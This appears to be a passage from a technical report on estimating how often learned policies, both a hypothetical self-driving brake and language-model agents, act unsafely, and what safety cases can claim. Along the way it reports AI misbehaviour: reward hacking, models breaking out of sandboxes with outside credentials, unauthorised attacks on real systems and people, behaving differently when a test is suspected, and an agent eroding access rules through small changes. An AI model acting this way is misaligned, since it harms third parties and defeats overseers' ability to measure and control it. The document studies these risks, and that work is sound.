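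The list of hazards can be very long even for a simple product. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) used a language model to help apply STPA to an app that recommends hiking trails. It identified 145 losses for 20 groups of stakeholders, then 1,159 hazards, which were merged into 50. Some concern safety, such as sending people onto trails in dangerous conditions, while others are closer to product complaints, such as poor personalisation. Someone has to decide which hazards count before anyone can calculate p.

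*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* analyses a coding agent inside an AI company and acknowledges that different analysts would plausibly find different hazards. One of its hazards is that the safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities, which no single command causes. It also notes that code review checks individual changes and not their cumulative effect. An agent could weaken a company's access rules through 50 small changes, each of which a reviewer would approve. None of these changes would be in U(c) unless the context included the earlier ones.

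### Rare outputs of small models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, avoided these difficulties by targeting a single token, which can be identified without judgment. They drew prompts at random from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of Python code tokens ending in a colon, and estimated how often a given token was the model's top choice. The temperature was 0, so all the randomness came from the prompts.

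Their models were tiny, with one, two or four layers. For each model and distribution, they ran about 4.3 billion random prompts to establish the true probabilities and picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method had only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to be useful.

Two of the four methods use importance sampling. One makes prompt tokens more likely if they raise the target's score, treating each position in the prompt separately. The other changes the prompt one token at a time in a random walk, so it can also find combinations of tokens that together raise the score.

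The remaining two methods extrapolate from the model's internal numbers, called activations, and work without a prompt that triggers the target. Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits each recorded activation into two parts, which it assumes are independent, and combines every first part with every second part, so n runs yield n² artificial activations. The other method, which is the simplest, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

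The two importance sampling methods performed best. The version that treats positions separately did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones. Quadratic Logit Decomposition came third, and the bell curve was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. Wu and Hilton still think activation methods are promising, because importance sampling fails if nobody can find a triggering prompt. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, searching for an input that produces a particular output would be hopeless, but that output's probability would be easy to calculate by treating the outputs as random.

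The ranking depends partly on how they scored errors. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the penalty was

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gives a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gives a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero gives an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* objects that engineers would not have those probabilities in practice, and proposes a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero.

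It also applies multilevel splitting to activations. When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the scoring penalized underestimates much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could perform best, because it tends to overestimate. A safety team may prefer overestimates, but a tendency to overestimate does not provide a confidence bound, and any single estimate may still be too low.

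Wu and Hilton concede that a developer worried about one token could filter it out. An agent's important actions involve long sequences of tokens and responses from the outside world, and the paper's experiments include neither.

### One prompt, many answers

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead kept the prompt fixed and studied the randomness in the answer. They put 313 harmful requests to five models that developers had trained to refuse them. The table compares a single answer, built by always picking the most likely next token, with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1.

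| Model | Requests with a harmful top-token answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe if testers take one answer per request, but not after 10,000.

To avoid drawing so many answers, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling with an altered copy of the model as the proposal. They added a vector to the copy's activations that makes refusals less likely, then reweighted its answers. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and about 500 were enough to estimate a probability near 10⁻⁴. The method requires access to the model's weights, and they did not test it on agents. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also applies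 importance sampling to model outputs. It is motivated by agents, because if a billion people run them continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure will happen often.

Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷. For a reworded version with much the same meaning, it was 0.19, about 200,000 times higher. The lower estimate is hard to verify because the researchers' reference runs had only 10,000 answers per request, but at a probability of 0.19, a harmful answer would show up within a few dozen. An analyst would probably record both wordings as the same context, so testing one wording reveals little about the probability of an unsafe action in that context.

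### Forecasting the worst prompt

If prompts differ this much, a deployment with millions of them will probably include some that are far worse than any in the test set. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast how bad those prompts will be. They measured the probability that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, ranked the prompts, and extended the trend among the ten worst. With ψ = −ln(−ln p) as the score of a prompt with probability p, they fitted the straight line

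ln(1/n) = aψ + b

where 1/n is the share of prompts that score at least ψ, and a and b are constants.

On this line, the exponent of the probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is about 10⁻²·⁷ (0.002) for the worst in 10,000 and about 10⁻¹·⁸ (0.017) for the worst in 100,000.

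Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, using versions of Claude 3 and 3.5. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. About a third of forecasts were too low.

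In most of these tests, the "behaviour" was one exact sentence, because the model can compute a given sentence's probability in a single pass. A response that gave the same instructions in different words did not count. Angell and colleagues present their estimates, which take less computation, as a remedy for this.

Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned actions, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer writes for an application. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method that models all the prompts rather than only the worst ones. However, a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does with real tools.

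The forecasts depend on future prompts coming from the same distribution as the test prompts, and the tests covered at most a thousandfold increase. Extending the line from 1,000 prompts to a billion, a millionfold increase, would be much riskier.

Outside researchers usually can't see a commercial model's token probabilities. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used multilevel splitting to estimate how often prompts trigger extremely long replies, with as few as 200 runs. They tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But they generated the prompts with a random mathematical procedure, and warn against reading the results as rates in actual use.

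### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has come closest to estimating p for a language model in ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply from each and had a new model write a replacement. Another model then graded each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the contexts came from real users, the share of bad replies directly estimates the rate after release.

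The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates that the same graders later found. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training rewards a model). The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the graders found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, including the tools available to the model.

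Compared with assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor, the simulation was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 categories, though it did better where rates had changed a lot. It also replays only one reply at a time, whereas an agent may take hundreds of actions in a task.

### A published sandbox rate

Developers report some unsafe-action rates in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In one test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, testers deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

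The fall from 39% to 3.1% is strong evidence of improvement in situations like these. The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% means little unless the test was very large. With 1,000 scenarios per model, for example, two equally safe models would often differ by that much.

Neither percentage is p, because the testers designed the scenarios to offer an opening that agents seldom have in ordinary use. To convert the rate to p, an engineer would need to know how often such openings occur. If the model behaved as it did in the test, these actions would occur in about three tasks per million if one task in 10,000 offered an opening, and in 310 per million if one in 100 did. The model may also have recognised some scenarios as tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) raises this concern about the system card.

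Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 instead reports a rate from monitoring. Fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions contained unwanted actions aimed at completing the user's task. That is less than 1/300 of the sandbox rate for Mythos 5.2, but it doesn't show that the older model was safer, because most completions don't involve a situation that would prompt such actions.

### Errors of automated judges

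Nobody can read millions of an agent's actions, so developers use another model as a judge. Suppose an agent acts unsafely once in 100,000 actions, and the judge catches every unsafe action but wrongly flags one safe action in 1,000. In a million actions, the judge flags 10 unsafe ones and about 1,000 safe ones. About 99% of the flags are false, and an engineer who counted every flag as an unsafe action would report a rate about 100 times too high.

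| Safe actions wrongly flagged | False flags per million actions | Share of flags that are false | Rate from counting flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 99% | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 91% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 50% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in a million | 1 | 9% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The same judge would be good enough for the sandbox test, where a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would only raise the 3.1% figure to 3.2%.

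Some judges must have much lower false-alarm rates. OpenAI's grader for calculator hacking flagged only 1.7 in 100,000 simulated replies, so its false-alarm rate can't be much higher than that. All of those flags could still be false, and comparing the forecast with the rate after release would not reveal this, because Williams and colleagues used the same graders for both.

In principle, an engineer can correct for the errors. If the judge flags a share f of all actions, catches a share s of the unsafe ones and wrongly flags a share a of the safe ones, then

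p = (f − a) / (s − a)

In the first row of the table, f is 0.00101 and a is 0.001, so the estimate of p depends on the tiny difference between them. If the engineer believes a is 0.00099, the estimate doubles. Measuring a to within 1% would take about 10 million safe actions with reliable labels.

Having people check the flags is far easier. To estimate p with a relative error of 10%, the team needs about 100 unsafe actions, so it must run 10 million actions and review about 10,100 flags. At a minute each, this takes about 170 hours. A second automated judge could reduce the work, but only if it makes different mistakes. If the second judge also flags half of the first judge's false alarms, 98% of the remaining flags are still false.

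Importance sampling is also vulnerable to false alarms. With 500 weighted answers and a true probability of 10⁻⁴, one false alarm on an answer with a weight of 1 adds 0.002 to the estimate, 20 times the true value.

Reviewing flagged actions also can't show which unsafe actions the judge missed. If the judge catches only 80% of unsafe actions, it misses two of the 10 in every million. Those two are among nearly a million unflagged actions, so a random check of 10,000 of them would almost certainly find neither. Engineers can plant known unsafe actions and count how many the judge catches, but the agent's own unsafe actions may be harder to spot. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could cause harm that evades detection.

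A search can also miss incidents by leaving out the records that contain them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests that a configuration error had connected to the internet. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them but missed the fourth because it left out some transcripts of tests with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The two searches found almost the same incidents, but the first gives a rate of about one in 47,000 transcripts and the second about one in 120 million.

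## Where does the distribution of contexts come from, and what if it is wrong?

The rates from Anthropic's two searches differ by a factor of about 2,500 because the second search covered far more transcripts, most of which showed no sign of internet access. Any estimate of p has a similar weakness because it depends on μ, the weight of each context, which engineers usually know less well than the policy. Software engineers call a description of how often each kind of use occurs an operational profile.

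### Four sources of weights

Operating logs are the most direct source of the distribution. The operator counts how often its vehicles met each context and divides by the total number of decisions. These counts can go out of date quickly. Atlanta accounted for about 2.4% of Waymo's driverless miles up to March 2026, but Waymo's totals to June imply that Atlanta accounted for about 6% of the miles in the next three months. A distribution built from the miles up to March would have given Atlanta less than half its actual share for those three months.

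Before there are any logs, engineers can define an operating domain (the conditions in which the vehicle may run) and measure how common each condition is within it. Yang, Di and colleagues, in *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4*, describe such a domain under six headings from the US road safety regulator: physical infrastructure, operational constraints such as speed limits, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions and zones. Weather records and traffic counts can supply many of the frequencies. They won't show how often a van hides a pedestrian, so someone would have to observe traffic and count those cases.

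Another option is to fit a model to recorded driving and let it generate traffic. Recordings contain too few dangerous events for this to work on its own. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) adjusts the probability of each human error, such as a driver failing to look, to bring the simulated mix of crashes closer to accident statistics. In each round, it multiplies the probability by a factor between 0.5 and 2, runs the simulation again and recalibrates. The method assumes that the crash rate from an error is proportional to the error's probability. That is reasonable if one error is enough to cause a crash, but if a crash takes two independent errors, doubling both probabilities quadruples the crash rate. Matching the crash statistics also doesn't show that the model produces the right number of near misses, and a learned brake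 will encounter many more near misses than crashes.

Experts can fill the remaining gaps, but Leveson notes that people find slow changes harder to imagine than dramatic ones, and so judge them less likely. An expert asked about the invented car might think of a city-wide power cut before a gradual increase in delivery vans, although the vans would do more to hide pedestrians.

The four sources also treat contexts that nobody has recorded in different ways.

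| Source | Weight of a context nobody has recorded |
|---|---|
| Operating logs | Zero, unless engineers set some weight aside |
| Defined operating domain | Zero outside the domain; inside it, part of the weight of a broader class |
| Fitted scenario model | Above zero for new combinations of familiar elements, zero for elements missing from the model |
| Expert judgment | Above zero if an expert thinks of it, but the number is a guess |

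A weight of zero is correct only if the context can't occur. A car restricted to dry roads can still encounter rain. ISO 21448, a car industry standard, covers dangers that arise even when every part works. According to Yang and colleagues, it puts unknown hazardous scenarios in their own category, Area 3. Engineers are supposed to reduce the probability of these scenarios to an acceptable level, which is difficult when nobody can list them.

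Logs give a rough idea of how much is missing from them. Suppose a team sorts a million logged contexts into types and finds 40 types that occurred exactly once. By the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next context will be of a new type is then about 40 in a million, or 4 × 10⁻⁵. The estimate uses types seen once because they came closest to not being seen at all. In this example, the total probability of the unseen contexts is nearly twice the invented car's p. If the car acted unsafely in all of them, they would add more to its probability of acting unsafely than everything the team had tested. The estimate depends on how finely the team divides the types, and it assumes that the next context comes from the same streets as the last million.

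A search can also find missing contexts. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (Innes, Ireland and colleagues, 2023) combines STPA with a driving simulator to find conditions that break the analysts' assumptions. Its example is a unit that locks a car's doors when the wheels turn, on the assumption that the wheels turn whenever the car moves. A car sliding on ice with its wheels stopped would break that assumption. The analysts can then add this context to their list, but they still need a weight for it.

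### The same car in another city

The invented car doesn't have one true p. In the table below, its network behaves the same way in every row, and only the context weights, which are also invented, change.

| Where and when | Clear road | Wet road | Hidden pedestrian | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 0.989 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Same streets in the rainy season | 0.799 | 0.200 | 0.001 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
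| Motorway | 0.98999 | 0.010 | 0.00001 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Outside a school at closing time | 0.970 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The car is about 180 times more likely to act unsafely outside the school than on the motorway. This is an example of the reference-class problem. A single decision belongs to many groups, such as decisions in this city, in this month or at this hour, and each group has its own rate of unsafe actions. An insurer may want the yearly average, while parents outside the school need the rate in the last row.

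Records of human driving show how large such differences are on real roads, although different conditions may be difficult for a network. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026). On freeways, *From stoplights to on ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, reports 2.4 injury crashes per million miles in Atlanta and 0.7 in Phoenix. Human crash rates are also roughly two to six times the average between midnight and 4 a.m., but those hours contain only 1.5% of human mileage, so they have little effect on the overall rate.

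*Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) took this into account when comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers. It calculated that people driving in the same places and at the same times as Waymo's fleet would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average human driver, depending on the type of crash. Night driving explains part of the increase. Roughly 6% of Waymo's miles are driven overnight, about four times the human share. If people crashed five times as often as average in those hours, the extra night driving alone would raise the human crash rate used for comparison by about 18%. The fleet also spends more of its time in densely populated areas.

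This correction works because people also drive at night and in city centres, so there are crash records to reweight. But it covers only conditions that someone has measured. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that adjusting for miles driven is not enough, because a fair comparison also depends on geography, road type, operating conditions and the operating domain.

### How far p can move

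Suppose hidden pedestrians actually account for 0.005 of the invented car's decisions instead of 0.001, and clear roads for correspondingly less. Then

p = 0.985 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.010 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.005 × 0.02 ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁴

This is nearly five times the original figure, although the policy hasn't changed. The increase equals the weight moved, 0.004, times the difference between the two contexts' unsafe-action probabilities. Moving the same weight from clear roads to wet roads would raise p by only 2%. The team can therefore use a rough estimate of how often wet roads occur, but it needs an accurate one for hidden pedestrians.

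The weights of rare contexts are the hardest to estimate. A log of 10,000 independent contexts would contain about ten with a hidden pedestrian, and a count of ten is compatible with any weight from about 0.0005 to 0.0018 at 95% confidence.

Two general bounds limit the damage from wrong weights. Let ν be the distribution of contexts in actual use. If no context is more than B times as frequent as the team assumed, then

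p in use ≤ B × p

because each context's contribution can grow at most B-fold. In the example B is 5, so the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, only slightly above the true value. A team can apply the same factor to a confidence bound on p. But if a context has an assumed weight of zero and then occurs, no finite B is large enough.

The other bound allows for such surprises. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest amount by which two distributions can disagree about the probability of any group of contexts:

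δ = ½ × sum of |ν(c) − μ(c)| over all contexts c

p in use ≤ p + δ

In the example δ is 0.004, so the bound is about 0.004, some 40 times the true value. The bound is this loose because it covers the worst case, in which the car always acts unsafely in the contexts that gained weight. To claim a p of about 10⁻⁵ this way, a team needs δ to be of that order too. Measuring the weight of wet roads alone with a standard error of 10⁻⁵ would take about 100 million independent contexts, and next year's weather would also have to match the weather in that sample.

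If the team knows that the unsafe-action probability is at most M in every context, it can tighten the bound on the increase in p to δ × M. If the car met a limit of 10⁻³ in every context, as suggested earlier, a δ of 0.004 could add at most 4 × 10⁻⁶ to p. This is a strong practical reason to set limits for each context, but the limit must also hold in contexts nobody has thought of.

### Preparing for a worse mix

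Engineers can report the highest p that any plausible set of weights would give, which is called a distributionally robust estimate. If "plausible" means that no context is more than B times as frequent as assumed, the engineer multiplies the weight of the most dangerous context by B, then that of the next most dangerous, and so on until the weights add up to 1. The result is the tail average over the worst 1/B of contexts.

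| B | Worst share of contexts | Robust estimate for the invented car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 50% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 20% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 10% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 1% | 0.0021 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 |

However, the car has to be much better to pass. With B = 10, a team can guarantee a robust estimate below 10⁻⁵ by showing that the ordinary p is below 10⁻⁶. By the rule of three, that takes 3 million tests without an unsafe action instead of 300,000. The team may also spend money preparing for a mix of contexts that no city has.

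Engineers still have to choose B, and they can use past variation to set a minimum. If the share of hidden pedestrians differs threefold between cities where the car already runs, B should be at least 3 for a new city. They can't tell from past records how much the mix will change in future. A weight of zero also stays zero when multiplied by B, so the estimate can't account for contexts missing from the list unless engineers reserve some weight for them and assume the worst case for them.

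### When the simulator is wrong

Even perfect weights don't help if the simulator misrepresents what happens in each context. Simulated camera images are a particular problem, because a detector can succeed on them and fail on real ones. Innes and Ramamoorthy avoided simulated images in their braking experiment. They ran the real detector on photographs of traffic and trained a small network to predict when it would miss an obstacle. They trained the network on 37,498 obstacles, using each vehicle's type, position and angle, and how much of it was hidden. The network then replaced the detector in the simulator.

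Given one obstacle that the detector found and one that it missed, the predictor rated the first as easier to detect about 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that it doesn't account for the weather, the time of day or reflections from the road. It also can't produce false detections, so it could estimate how often a car fails to brake but not how often it brakes when nothing is there. Needless braking is the invented car's only unsafe action on clear and wet roads, so the predictor would leave it out.

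Researchers have often compared simulators with reality, but rarely on safety. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) lists 107 studies that compare sensor data or perception and 96 that compare the vehicle's behaviour or path. Only 34 measure safety outcomes, and 23 report no measure. A close match between simulated and real images is weak evidence about a rare failure, because the few details that confuse a network may barely affect the overall similarity. Recorded images can show whether a detector would have detected the pedestrian, but not what the camera would have recorded next if the car had braked.

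Errors in the simulator multiply with errors in the weights. If a real camera misses hidden pedestrians' feet in 4% of images instead of 2%, and such pedestrians are also five times as common as assumed, the car's p is about 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, nine times the original estimate. A team can check the 4% with a few thousand real images, but checking the final p directly would take millions of real decisions.

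### Opponents and people who adapt

A context distribution describes what happens when nobody is trying to make the policy fail. An opponent looks for the context where failure is most likely. If someone learns that the invented car often misses pedestrians behind vans and stages that scene in one of every 1,000 decisions, the car's p nearly doubles, to 4.2 × 10⁻⁵. For each staged scene, the relevant probability is 0.02, the value for the worst context.

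The opponent can also try again. A stochastic policy that acts unsafely with probability 0.02 has a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 50 independent attempts. For language models, Angell and colleagues' results suggest that searching for an unsafe context may take no more than rewording a request. The most useful measure is therefore the chance of at least one failure in the worst context the opponent can create, over as many attempts as they can make. An unrestricted worst case would be too strict, because almost any network fails in some context.

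People can also change the weights without meaning any harm. Suppose a new version of the network halves its failure rate with hidden pedestrians, from 0.02 to 0.01, but people come to trust the cars and step out from behind vans twice as often. The weight of that context rises from 0.001 to 0.002, and its contribution to p stays at 2.0 × 10⁻⁵. Data collected before the release would show only the improvement. Leveson argues more broadly that systems tend to move towards higher risk over time. Releasing the cars in stages and measuring the weights again after each stage would reveal the change, but only after some people had been exposed to it.

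A fleet can also change its own surroundings. In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dead traffic lights that day. The cars normally treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), these requests created a backlog, and the resulting delays added to congestion in some cases. Stanford CIS, a centre for research on technology and law, says some of the robotaxis were blocking one another.

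The context "dead traffic light" had been rare but became common within hours. If a fleet normally meets ten dead lights a day and mishandles one in 1,000, it makes a mistake about once every 100 days, but it would make about seven during an outage like this one. The number could be higher, because the response to each car depended on how many others were waiting. Tests of one car at one dead light would miss this effect unless the context included the backlog.

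### Policies that recognise a test

Some policies can tell, or at least suspect, that they are being tested. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in such an evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) discusses this among other obstacles to overseeing AI agents.

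A model may consider that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic's own audit comes closer to measuring an effect. According to cheema, an automated judge concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

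The value of p can depend heavily on how often the agent suspects it is being tested. Suppose an agent acts unsafely with probability 10⁻⁶ when it suspects a test and 10⁻³ when it does not. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs but in only 1% of real tasks, testers will measure a rate of 4.1 × 10⁻⁵, while the rate in use will be 9.9 × 10⁻⁴, about 24 times higher.

Reweighting can correct this error if the testers can identify the runs in which the agent doesn't suspect a test. These make up 4% of the tests and 99% of real use, so each gets a weight of about 25. But if the agent suspects a test every time, there are no such runs to reweight. The testers will measure 10⁻⁶ however many runs they do, and the results will contain no sign of the 10⁻³. As a proposal distribution for importance sampling, these tests give zero probability to the failures that happen without suspicion. The general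 bounds don't help either, because B is infinite and δ is 0.99, so p could be almost anything.

The same gap makes good results hard to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in a set of tests, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of the evaluation. Either could produce the same scores. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems, warns that a model that can deceive and can recognise tests could appear harmless during an evaluation and act differently afterwards.

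Testers can try to make test runs resemble real use, as OpenAI does by replaying real conversations. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's internals, so that they can detect unspoken suspicion of being tested and steer the model's activations during a test. Steering could reduce the suspicion, but it might also change other behaviour, in which case the results might not apply to the unsteered model that people will use. Monitoring models on real tasks avoids artificial tests, but AISI's testing indicates that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

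Models can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise through software those people relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The mistake was more understandable in the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, because the models' instructions wrongly described the environment as a simulation without internet access.

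In STPA, an attack on real people is an unsafe control action whatever the model believes. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A tester who excluded such runs from the count would assume that the model never mistakes real use for a simulation.

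## What can a safety argument built on these estimates claim?

Regulators usually want to know whether a system is safe enough, and they can't tell that from an estimate of p. In industries such as rail, nuclear power and aviation, developers answer the question with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. A safety case for a learned policy can include test results, but it also needs several claims that no test can establish.

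### An argument for the braking network

Suppose the makers of the hypothetical car freeze its network and simulate a million independent decisions, drawing the contexts from their driving logs. They count 22 unsafe actions, the number expected if p = 2.2 × 10⁻⁵. To argue from that count that the car is safe enough, they need six steps.

| Link | What the makers offer | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
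| The unsafe sets are complete | An STPA and an outside review | Judgment |
| The context weights match use | Driving logs, with an allowance for error | Statistics for past driving, judgment for future driving |
| The simulator is adequate | A comparison with real camera images, with an allowance for error | Statistics for the images, judgment for everything else |
| The test bound holds | 22 unsafe actions in a million tests | Statistics, if the tests are independent and the counting is accurate |
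| The unsafe-action rate converts to a hazard rate | STPA's worst-case assumption | A cautious convention; anything less cautious needs data |
| The hazard rate is tolerable | A comparison with human drivers | Judgment, within the law |

The exact 95% upper bound on the simulated rate is 3.1 × 10⁻⁵. The makers double it in case some contexts are twice as common on the road as in the logs. They double it again in case the real car acts unsafely twice as often as the simulated one, which gives 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per decision. Running ten times as many tests with the same failure rate would reduce this only to 9.8 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing either factor of 2 to 1.5 would lower it slightly more.

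The makers can defend a claim about unsafe actions, but not yet one about injuries, because they haven't shown how often an unsafe action leads to an injury. At ten decisions a second, a rate of 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per decision allows about 4.5 unsafe actions an hour, and the worst-case assumption counts each one as a hazard. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison had 3.91 injury crashes per million miles, or about one in 10,000 hours at 25 miles per hour. To match them, the makers would have to show that at most one unsafe action in 46,000 leads to an injury crash. If only one hidden pedestrian in 50 steps out, that accounts for a factor of at most 50 of the 46,000 needed.

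### The claim in full

The strongest claim that the evidence supports is this:

> Version 7 of the braking network, with its random choices switched on, takes an action the analysts listed as unsafe in at most 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ of its decisions on the streets and in the weather that the logs cover. This figure is four times a 95% upper confidence bound from a million simulated decisions. The factor of four rests on the assumptions that no context is more than twice as common in use as in the logs, and that the real car acts unsafely at most twice as often as the simulated one in every context.

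The claim covers only the actions on the list, so the makers can't conclude that unsafe actions they failed to identify are rare. For hidden pedestrians, the analysts listed only "no braking" as unsafe. Suppose gentle braking also fails to stop the car in time, and the network brakes gently in 10% of these encounters. This would add 10⁻⁴ to p, making it more than five times as high, but the makers would still count 22 unsafe actions.

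A more thorough hazard analysis makes such gaps less likely. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* surveyed 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with learned components and found only two that also modelled how developers build those components. It proposes DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for each stage of development and for the layers inside the network. For a learned emergency brake, these loops add entries to the analysis such as a developer designing an incomplete reward function and a network layer extracting too little information from its input.

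Those entries could help explain why a network fails to brake, but they aren't braking actions, so they wouldn't add gentle braking to the unsafe set. The survey's researchers rated their own method "comprehensive" and ordinary STPA "partial", though theirs takes more time. A longer list is useful but not necessarily complete.

Some contexts can also still be dangerous when the claim is true. The network already fails to brake for one hidden pedestrian in 50. The 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ limit would still hold if the car also acted unsafely every time in another context that made up one decision in 10,000.

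The result doesn't carry over to version 8 either. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) discusses a similar problem with ordinary software. After a failure and a repair, testers can start again from zero, or keep the whole record and assume that the repair changed nothing. The paper cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that keeping the record is more conservative.

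After a failure, testers can start again or keep the record. Under the exact bound, which option requires fewer additional tests depends on when the failure occurs. Suppose they want to show a failure probability below one in 1,000. If the software fails on test 500, they need about 3,000 more tests if they start again, but 4,200 if they keep the record. If it fails on test 2,500, starting again still takes about 3,000, but keeping the record takes only about 2,200. A cautious team would run the larger number.

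A retrained network may be worse than the one it replaces, so it is not cautious to assume that the change made no difference. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, study claims such as "proven in use" and "globally at least equivalent", combining statistical evidence with a claim of improvement. The car's makers would need evidence that version 8 is at least as good as version 7, which they could get most directly by testing version 8.

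### A published argument for image classifiers

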